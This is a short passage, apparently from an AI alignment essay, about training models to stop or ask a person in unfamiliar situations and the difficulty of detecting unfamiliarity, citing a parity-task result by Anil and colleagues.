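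The remaining option is to train models to stop or ask a person when a situation is unfamiliar. According to Pope's principle, training an action in one circumstance makes similar actions more likely in similar circumstances, which gives some reason to expect this caution to spread. But the model has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, and that ability might also work only in a limited range of situations. Anil and colleagues' parity models lacked it, and answered strings with unfamiliar numbers of 1s without any indication that their answers were unreliable.
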